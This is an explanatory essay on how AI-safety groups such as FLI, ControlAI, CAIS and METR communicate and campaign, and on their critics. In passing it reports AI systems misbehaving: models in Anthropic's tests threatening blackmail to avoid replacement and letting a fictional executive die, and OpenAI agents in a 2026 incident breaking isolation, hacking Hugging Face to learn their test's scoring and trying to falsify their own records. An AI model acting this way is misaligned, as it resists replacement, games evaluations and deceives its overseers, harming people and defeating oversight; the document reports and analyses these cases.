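The March declaration repeats the prohibition as one of its 33 clauses, with a small change of wording. The October version requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the March version requires only that it *can* be. The March condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. FLI may not have intended the difference.

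Most of the declaration is about other matters, including a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, tests of whether chatbots make users more suicidal, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Its first part, on human control, comes closest to the concerns of people who fear extinction. Besides the prohibition, that part would require powerful systems to have an off-switch and forbid designing AI to copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown.

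### A different reason for each audience

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also changes its argument to suit its audience. In its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed protecting "the presidency from AI loss-of-control", keeping AI free of ideological agendas and saving American workers' jobs. FLI thus presented loss of control, which is usually discussed as a threat to humanity's future, as a threat to the president's authority.

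Advocates talk to security officials about weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) describes a partnership with FLI that covers AI's connections with nuclear and biological weapons, cybersecurity and the military. In Florida, FLI has worked with Governor Ron DeSantis on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The G20 Interfaith Forum's account of the New Orleans meeting, *Keep the Future Human*, gives the subject as how AI could help or hurt humanity, "especially young people".

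CAIS has varied its tone even more. When it appointed John Sherman in 2025, he said companies were building machines that could soon "end all life on Earth", and that this had to stop. Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* also quotes his plan to make existential risk a normal topic of conversation at home. When Josué Estrada became CAIS's chief operating officer, he said that choices about AI would shape "our families' safety, our jobs, and our way of life". Sherman soon left, and Estrada's message is much easier to present to a senator.

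ControlAI's García Martínez avoids such differences to keep politicians' trust. FLI is less likely to lose that trust than it might seem, because its messages don't contradict each other and its mission statement openly mentions extreme risks. Someone who believes AI could take over can honestly tell a president that it threatens the presidency. The advertisements are more open to criticism, because the published excerpts don't tell a viewer in Iowa who agrees that AI should not raise children about the ban that FLI also wants.

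### Paying people who already have an audience

Campaigners have begun to pay for videos on other people's channels because those channels reach far more people than their own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme by the author Hank Green, and that episode drew 1.8 million views.

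FLI funds creators through a digital media accelerator, which has supported 30 projects since 2025. FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month on it. That would come to $1.2 million a year, a small part of what FLI set aside for television-style advertisements in five states.

The Frame Fellowship supports about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society. Posts about automation at work count toward this quota as much as posts about the risk of catastrophe, so a fellow could meet it without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT, mostly covers AI through work and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora, whom the groups in San Francisco and Berkeley would struggle to reach directly.

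In October 2026 CAIS supported a larger effort called Team Human. Creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including the science presenters Lindsay Nikole and Kyle Hill, published videos asking their followers to sign the statement calling for a slowdown. CAIS plans to deliver the signatures to legislators. It also held a songwriting contest about life with AI. The winning entry, a folk song about the creative and environmental losses when machines make art, again has little to do with extinction.

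Creators who accept a campaign's money don't always agree with it. Green told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he had taken ControlAI's money and takes the opposing view seriously. He had also interviewed Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel without sponsorship. His doubts may make him a more useful messenger, since they give viewers reason to think he isn't simply repeating what a sponsor wants. But a campaign that relies on people like him risks having them tell their audience not to worry.

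#### Telling viewers who paid

When ControlAI sponsors one episode, the creator can say so at the start, and YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions. A fellowship or general grant is harder to disclose because the funder hasn't paid for a particular video. A viewer who sees one post about AI and jobs can't tell that the creator had agreed to make 60% of her posts about AI that month. American guidance on endorsements is mainly about products and services, so it fits poorly when someone is paid to spread an idea.

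Campaigners would do well to disclose more than the rules require. They say they are alerting the public to a danger that companies play down, and opponents already call them a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A creator who hid a grant would make that accusation look true, even if she believed every word of her video. She could easily name the funder and the quota in a line on her profile. She might lose a few viewers, but they could otherwise learn about the grant later from a hostile journalist.

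#### What a view is worth

View counts measure how much attention a video attracted, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views, though the new title doesn't indicate how well the video explains the risk.

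Subscriber totals are weaker still. Team Human's total of 300 million counts someone who follows three of the creators as three people, and many subscribers will never have seen the videos. Politicians also care mainly about their own voters, while a popular channel's audience is spread over many countries.

Signatures are a better measure because each one requires a decision, and emails to representatives are better still. ControlAI already helps supporters send such emails, so it could count how many come from people who found it through a sponsored video. If 1.8 million views led to 18,000 emails, one view in a hundred would have produced some political pressure. If they led to 180, the money might do more good paying for briefings. ControlAI should also count how many people are still willing to act a few months later, since a frightening title could attract people who soon lose interest.

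### Would these allies support a ban?

One objection to broad coalitions is that people who join because of concerns about chatbots or jobs may not care about preventing extinction, which is partly why ControlAI avoids those issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's endorsement fits the objection well. It supports only "the spirit" of the declaration's principles and affirms the five headings under which they appear. All the signatories agree with the principles in spirit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The endorsement then adds eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, none of which concerns superintelligence. The Tech Institute also insists that AI has limitations and cannot replace the knowledge and hands-on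 experience that many jobs require. Campaigners for prohibition fear almost the opposite, that AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything. Both can agree that companies should slow down, but a union that expects AI to remain limited has little reason to use its influence to seek a ban on superhuman AI.

Speakers at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 also differed in their concerns. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control". The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports that Chip Roy, a Republican from the neighbouring district in Texas, talked about unemployment, the dignity of work and God giving people dominion over the planet. Roy's argument might lead him to support either a ban or retraining and limits on data collection.

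Campaigners inside the movement recognise the problem. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan volunteer group, talks to the public about accountability and protecting families. In *Announcing Humans in Control*, the group acknowledges that its volunteers might end up promoting policies "that do not reduce the risks HIC is concerned about", and says it addresses this through training, community agreements and clear core messages. That may work for volunteers who joined the group and accept its priorities, but FLI can't use training to change the priorities of the American Federation of Teachers.

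The coalition builders can fairly reply that the same systems cause several of the harms. Tegmark told AFP that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. If he is right, a worker who only wants to keep her job has as much reason to oppose superintelligence as someone who fears extinction. Javorsky kept hearing a related argument in New Orleans, that the participants would "not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got this one wrong. The participants approved the prohibition on superintelligence with at least 94% support, since the least popular principle won that much.

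Some smaller laws could also reduce the larger danger. If a state created an office to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, the office would need technical staff, access to models before release and the power to block a product that fails. A later legislature could tell the same office to test whether models can hack into computers or resist shutdown, which would be much easier than creating a new office. Liability works similarly, because a company that must pay for harm to children has a reason to control its systems better in general.

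But people can accept the first steps without accepting the last one. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University supports a large part of the step-by-step programme. He told The National that government should require safety tests before and after release, including for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and should make companies liable for harm. But he thinks vague agreements to slow development could do more harm than good, because he attributes recent incidents to careless design and testing rather than improvements in AI's abilities. More testing would deal with the problem as he sees it, so supporting it gives him no reason to want a ban afterwards.

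ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode endorsed the declaration, and Justin Bullock of ARI endorsed it as an individual. Campaigners with a single demand evidently saw little harm in signing a document that contains it. But signing required little of them or the unions. A better test would be whether the unions and religious groups lobby for the ban in Sanders and Casar's bill when lawmakers could offer them something else in exchange for dropping it.

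Only seven of the 33 principles come under the heading of keeping humans in charge, so Congress could act on many of the others while leaving superintelligence lawful. It could make chatbots identify themselves, protect children from manipulation and hold companies liable for harm. A parents' group could reasonably accept that deal and stop campaigning. FLI would still have new regulators to build on, but it would have fewer allies in seeking its ban, and legislators could say they had already dealt with AI.

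## How research institutes communicate, and why many do not campaign

METR shares one of the campaigners' main fears and warns that people could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than humans, even if nobody intends this. But it doesn't campaign for a ban or a pause. It measures what AI systems can do, publishes the results, and hopes that governments, companies and the public will use them to avoid a catastrophe.

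In a post about how it presents its research, METR (2025) says there can be a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication, but that it generally puts accuracy and rigour first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence". Giving up influence is a real sacrifice for an organisation that thinks events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. The choice makes sense only if METR's reputation for accuracy matters more than the influence it gives up, or if other groups can do the campaigning.

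### Who pays the institutes and who gives them access

METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies give it free access to their models, but it takes no money from them. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. According to an undated post by its founder, Beth Barnes, METR was once open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It no longer accepts such gifts. METR still depends on the companies for access to their models, and a company could harm it by withdrawing that access.

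Apollo Research, a British institute known for testing whether AI models deceive people, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies whose accounts they check, which gives them a steady income but may make them reluctant to upset their customers. Apollo has a conflict-of-interest policy, which matters more for an evaluator that charges the companies it tests.

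Epoch AI, which also sells its work to AI companies, does not recommend policies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British institute that began at Oxford University, studies policy, so its researchers do recommend rules. They write mainly for officials and other researchers, and don't organise voters to demand those rules.

METR makes recommendations too, but mostly about its own subject. Soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, it published a post on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask whether agents had tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour. Some of this was work METR could do itself, and it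 published an investigation of the incident a month later. It had also helped develop the idea that companies should strengthen safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many AI companies have since adopted policies based on that idea.

### Choosing a title

Many people see only the title of a piece of research, so METR takes great care over its titles. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial and found that experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools from early that year. The programmers had expected to work faster, and afterwards still thought they had. METR's staff had to choose a title for the main chart, which they expected people to share without the paper.

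One option for the title was "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for this claim was stronger, because the slowdown could have been close to zero, while the developers' estimates were clearly wrong. That title would also have suited METR's staff, many of whom think AI is advancing quickly and worry that people are unprepared. But staff thought that leaving out the measured slowdown would not represent the result fairly. They put the slowdown in the title and added as much context as they could fit, including the programmers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks involved.

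METR's caution came partly from an earlier misunderstanding of its "time horizon" graph, the work it is best known for. The graph shows that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, measured by how long they take people. Many readers thought this applied to all kinds of tasks, but METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The paper discussed this limit at length, and METR later wished its blog post had been clearer.

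Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment to reach people who would never read the paper, and it drew 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. Both words have some basis in research that Anthropic published in June 2025, which is probably the work he used. Anthropic gave AI models control of email at invented companies. In one test, models often threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them. In a more contrived test, many models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die in a server room. "Murder" is a fair word for what the models chose to do in the second test, but a viewer who sees only the title can't know that the executive was fictional.

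Both METR and Spartz chose the more surprising of two accurate titles. Spartz wanted more viewers, and has since turned to stories about how AI might take over the world, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". METR chose its title because the other would have hidden a result that its staff found awkward, and it then added details to stop people from reading too much into the slowdown. It also tries to avoid tests that would frighten people without measuring anything meaningful, and aims to convince an informed and sceptical reader.

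A campaigner could reply that millions of people heard about Anthropic's research only because of Spartz's title. If the video explained that the tests were simulations, most viewers probably ended up better informed. The title did more harm among people who read it without watching the video and concluded that an AI had tried to kill someone.

### The case for staying out of campaigns

Political scientists call a network of recognised experts an epistemic community if its members share a policy goal, standards of evidence and beliefs about how their subject works. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI researchers. The nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences are an earlier example.

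Belfield lists five conditions that help such experts persuade governments:

1. the issue is prominent but uncertain;
2. the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
3. respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit the way institutions already work;
4. the decision is still at an early or technical stage;
5. the experts are credible, and more united than their opponents.

These conditions help to explain why METR protects its reputation. After the incident at Hugging Face, lawmakers wanted to know what had happened, and most of the evidence was inside OpenAI. OpenAI let METR's staff examine it, but probably wouldn't have done the same for a group that had been demanding a ban on its main project.

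An institute that campaigns could also lose the trust of one political party. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. Industry-backed super PACs call people in the field "doomers". A legislator who agrees with them can still use METR's measurements, because METR does not tell her how to vote.

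Not campaigning also makes it easier for an institute to publish unwelcome results. METR's trial with programmers found that AI tools slowed them down. METR had reasons to dislike this finding, but it had no campaign to protect. ControlAI tells lawmakers that superintelligence may be close, so if it had run the trial, the result would have given its opponents an easy reply. Its staff might still have published the result, but they would have had a strong reason to delay or bury it.

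Another reason for restraint is that METR's evidence cannot settle whether governments should ban superintelligence. The answer also depends on how much risk people should accept, what they would give up and whether other countries would comply. A researcher who measures how well AI can write software has no special authority on those questions. If she speaks about them as an expert, people may reasonably wonder whether her opinions affect her measurements.

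But Belfield's own examples show that experts can campaign successfully. A 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons had gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers by 2020. In 2018, 50 researchers boycotted the South Korean university KAIST because they feared that its work with an arms company would produce such weapons, and KAIST soon said it would not work on them. That year 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing a military contract, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The campaigners' expertise made their demands hard to ignore. They signed as individuals, which did not commit their employers or universities to a position, and researchers at METR could do the same.

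Belfield also expected experts to lose influence as AI became more political and the terms of the debate became more fixed. This has largely happened. Parliament and Congress now have proposals before them to ban superintelligence, and votes count for more in those debates than technical advice. Experts are also divided. According to the Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the human species. Institutes may still have the most influence on new technical questions, such as how to investigate an AI system that has misbehaved.

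### What closeness to AI companies can hide

Critics of this restraint reply that staying silent also affects what the public hears. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt those companies.

Barnes, METR's founder, has described similar pressures from experience. She signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left the company. In an undated comment, she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few people they trusted. She thought the agreement mattered less than other pressures. Confidentiality rules stop people from revealing what they have seen inside a company. Companies can also punish critics informally, by collaborating less with them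 or making life harder for their colleagues. And many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than advocates.

The wish not to sound like campaigners may be the hardest pressure to notice, because institutes impose it on themselves. A researcher who knows that a company has behaved badly may keep quiet because criticism would make her sound like a campaigner. Someone who follows METR's work could then be reassured by its silence. METR has tried to prevent this. It once published a clarification that its early tests with Anthropic and OpenAI were informal pilots, partly because it feared making the companies look safer than they were. Barnes has also said publicly that AI companies, including Anthropic, could do much more to support outside evaluation.

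METR acknowledges in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its relationships with companies influenced the design of that assessment, including a "silent exit option" for the companies that took part. This presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. If so, a company with alarming results could have left, and the published report would describe only those that stayed. METR also left out some interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not mark every omission in the text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval.

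Some of METR's other activities are confidential as well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitive information, from public to restricted even within METR, which cover its relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. METR needs such rules because companies share secrets with it, but the rules also make it harder for outsiders to judge how much influence those companies have over METR.

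A separate complaint is that neutral measurements can help the companies more than the public. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who has worked on several AI capability tests, including a task for METR, makes this argument about the time horizon graph. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the trend and recommended betting on AI agents. The essay also compares the graph to Moore's law, a forecast of steady progress in computer chips that chipmakers came to treat as a target. On this view, the graph attracts investment and sets a pace for companies to match, while everyone else bears the risk. The essay proposes testing instead for qualities that AI models ought to have. Measuring how easily people can monitor a model, for example, encourages companies to make models easier to monitor.

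Defenders of the graph reply that AI companies already believed in rapid progress and were working towards AI that could improve itself, while most of the public knew little about this. If the graph had mainly sped up the race, companies would probably set targets in hours and customers would choose models by their time horizons. The essay concedes that the graph may help governments, and its evidence of harm is a handful of articles that cite the graph. Investors had plenty of other reasons to put money into AI. But the essay is probably right that an institute influences events by choosing what to measure, even if it never recommends a policy.

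### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

METR sent two of its staff and a colleague on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

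The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but the investigators found only small trials of this.

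The investigators also explain what could be wrong with their findings. Most of the records were missing a little of the agents' activity. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. These made some mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The AI agents doing the analysis used a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also thought it might have made the attackers' behaviour look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

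In September, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti gave the incident one sentence in a short opinion piece for a radio station's website, in which he called for a ban. He described "a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents" that hacked its way "out of containment" and into another company worth billions. He didn't mention METR. He had no room for most of the detail, but his choices still show what a campaigner considers essential.

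| | METR's report | Miotti's article |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | A "swarm" of OpenAI's agents hacked another company |
| Dropped | The agents apparently wanted to learn how the scoring worked | No motive |
| Dropped | Missing records, unreliable AI analysts and OpenAI's right to redact | No caveats |
| Added | The extent of the security breach was outside its scope | The agents got "out of containment", and the company was worth billions |
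| Inferred | Whether the agents would have done something worse was outside its scope | Superintelligent "swarms" could overpower governments, so governments must ban them |

Miotti had good support for "out of containment", though it came from OpenAI, not METR. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". "Rogue" is more debatable. It fits agents that knowingly went beyond their instructions, but it also suggests that they had turned against people, whereas they seem to have been trying to pass a test. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

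The word "swarm" does more to support Miotti's argument. He uses it first for the agents in July and then in his definition of superintelligence, so a reader could easily conclude that what happened in July was a small version of what he fears. That may be true, but METR's report doesn't establish it, because the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

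Miotti could have made a stronger case by including the motive and writing that hundreds of AI agents broke into another company, apparently to find out how their test was scored. That is about as short as his version and closer to the evidence. It also supports a central argument for a ban, that AI could do great harm while pursuing a goal unrelated to hurting people.

The investigators also produced shorter accounts. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the report, reproduces a social media thread that starts with the most dramatic findings, including that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. One investigator went further in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. This is close to Miotti's view, but the investigator presents it as a personal opinion, not on behalf of the employer or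 the other investigators, so readers can accept the findings without accepting the warning.

#### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation, but it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

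The investigators also worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The campaigners' complaint is at least partly right, because closeness to OpenAI probably made the report gentler in places. But without that closeness there would have been no report, and most campaigners could only repeat what OpenAI chose to publish.

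When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was posted on LessWrong, a commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. If companies would not agree, the commenter wanted a law requiring such access after serious incidents. This law would remove much of the conflict of interest, because investigators would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to get access. METR could argue for the law without campaigning for a ban, and the law would give campaigners better evidence.

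### Two kinds of communication compared

METR and ControlAI work towards very different kinds of success, and this affects most of what they publish.

| | METR | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Informed sceptics, officials and AI companies | Lawmakers and the voters who might write to them |
| Form | Papers, charts and long reports | Briefings, opinion articles, advertisements and sponsored videos |
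| Uncertainty | Explains the limits of a result, in the title if there is room | Warns the public in plain terms, but gives donors rough odds of success |
| Outside checking | Companies comment on some drafts, but outsiders can't see most confidential data | Others can count its signatories, but can't observe its private briefings |
| Recommendations | Mostly about tests, safeguards and investigations | A ban on superintelligence |
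| Success | People understand the evidence and use it | Signatures, public statements and eventually a law |

ControlAI can tell much more easily than METR whether it is succeeding, because it can count signatures every week, while METR may never learn whether a chart changed an official's mind. But a more alarming message may bring in more signatures even if it is less accurate, so ControlAI's staff have to set their own limits. METR faces a smaller temptation to exaggerate whenever one of its charts spreads widely, which is why its rule against chasing clicks is useful.

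Outside checks on METR's work are weaker than its long reports might suggest. A company can correct factual errors in a draft, but it also has an interest in how the report makes it look. Independent researchers could repeat the trial with programmers, but not the analysis of the Hugging Face incident unless OpenAI gave them the same records. They therefore have to rely on the investigators' honesty about what went wrong.

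### Organisations that do both

Palisade Research began as a research organisation and moved towards public communication. Its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can escape human control. A couple of years after founding Palisade, he decided that there was plenty of such research and that the field needed more people to explain it. He has since appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in a documentary whose trailer has 5.8 million views.

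Ladish learned to talk about the subject by starting conversations with strangers in bars, airports and taxis. Researchers' technical terms meant nothing to them, so he began saying, "I think we might all die", and they wanted to hear more. He and METR are both trying to be honest, but they communicate very differently because he tells people what he believes and METR reports what it measured.

A researcher who explains his field can correct a journalist's mistakes and answer questions that a hired spokesperson could not. But when Palisade publishes another experiment, sceptics will know what its founder wants people to conclude, and may suspect that he designed it to alarm the public, even if he would have run it anyway. Palisade can answer them best by publishing enough detail for a critic to repeat the work. Ladish may also have been too quick to call the research plentiful, because nobody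 could have understood the events of July 2026 from earlier experiments alone.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did the opposite and hired an outside communicator, the podcast host John Sherman. It could hardly have kept him after his remark about burning down AI labs came out, because any opponent could have quoted it to discredit all of CAIS's work, including papers by people who had never met him.

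CAIS could probably have found the remark before it hired Sherman, since he spoke in public for a living. But more careful checks would only partly solve the problem, because people who are good at alarming an audience have often said alarming things, and people who have never said anything controversial may be poor at getting attention. A protest group can tolerate more controversy over its staff's remarks because it doesn't expect officials to rely on its research.

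Transformer reported in November 2025 that Sherman had started his own organisation to talk to the general public about extinction from AI. This probably suits both sides better, because he can speak more freely and a careless remark will no longer put CAIS's research at risk. CAIS's lobbying body, the CAIS Action Fund, is legally separate, but the shared name gives CAIS less protection. A senator annoyed by the fund's lobbying will probably remember that when she reads a CAIS paper.

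This was less of a problem for MIRI when it began campaigning publicly, because it had already lost confidence in its main research programme and no longer had to protect that work's reputation. FLI limits the problem by having outside experts grade AI companies for its safety index. A company with a bad grade can object that FLI chose the experts, but it can't dismiss the grade as the opinion of FLI's campaign staff.

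## The case against these campaigns

Critics of these campaigns fall into two groups with nearly opposite aims. Researchers and activists who work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, want stricter rules for AI companies and think that talk of extinction gets in the way. Critics from the industry and its political allies mostly want lighter rules, and accuse a few rich donors of funding the alarm. Both groups doubt that AI will kill everyone, but campaigners can rarely satisfy both with the same answer.

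### The harms that extinction talk leaves out

Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). FLI cited the paper in its March 2023 letter, which annoyed its authors. DAIR (2023) replied within days that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. It pointed to companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

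DAIR also disliked the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes a machine sound responsible for what its builders did. Someone who reads that "rogue agents" broke into Hugging Face, for example, may blame the agents, although OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and failed to contain them. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute makes a similar point about rogue AI, holding companies responsible for neglecting standard cybersecurity, according to the institute's *Press Archives*. On this view, the remedy is ordinary security and liability law, which doesn't require settling whether AI could end the human race.

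Critics also complain that campaigners reinforce AI companies' claims. The companies attract investment by promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a campaigner who warns that AGI could soon kill everyone is agreeing that it is close and enormously powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* compares the result to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. Governments may also conclude that they must get AGI before China does, and help the companies instead of restraining them. AI Now gives a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and got little for it. Meanwhile, nurses and parents, who know what AI does in a hospital or a classroom, lose influence to technical experts.

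This argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere, but it implies that the companies gain from the warnings. That was easier to believe in 2023, when Sam Altman could sign a statement about extinction without hurting OpenAI. By September 2026, such warnings were prompting politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* concludes that, as marketing, the warnings would be "a massive failure". AI Now's point about governments is stronger, because a minister who believes campaigners that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that it would be impossible to control, has a reason to race to build it.

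The third complaint is about politics. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Officials who see "AI safety" as the other side's cause may then also resist rules on biased hiring software. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) raises nearly the opposite concern, that extinction sounds too neutral. Nobody is in favour of it, so a politician can oppose it without confronting the people who profit from AI today. ControlAI considers it an advantage that nobody favours extinction.

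The issue is polarised, but not completely. Before the November 2026 elections, two senior Republican senators were negotiating with a Democrat over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

### An experiment on distraction

The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three preregistered online experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 10,800 participants through the survey platform Prolific between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

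Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

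The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | P-value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
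| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, from the second study, is a fall of 0.42 points, as expected if the distraction claim is true. It is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and there was no similar fall in the third study. A simple average of the two impact estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so the effect is small even on a reading that favours the critics.

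Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading about existential risks evidently did not distract them from bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

### Why unchanged concern doesn't settle the matter

The critics' main fear is about how institutions divide limited attention and money. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings in a year, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two institutes. Rating each risk separately doesn't force such a choice, since a person can rate two dangers at nine out of ten. Readers could stay just as worried about discrimination while a committee stopped holding hearings on it. The experiments also asked some participants to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the separate ratings. The experiments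 also measured opinions after a single reading, not after months of coverage.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes herself said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Some people who worry about extinction claim more, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

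#### Funders

Donors kept funding work on AI's present effects after the risk of extinction became news, although they might have given more otherwise. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million for three. Both grants were larger per year than Ford's 2021 grants to the same groups. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

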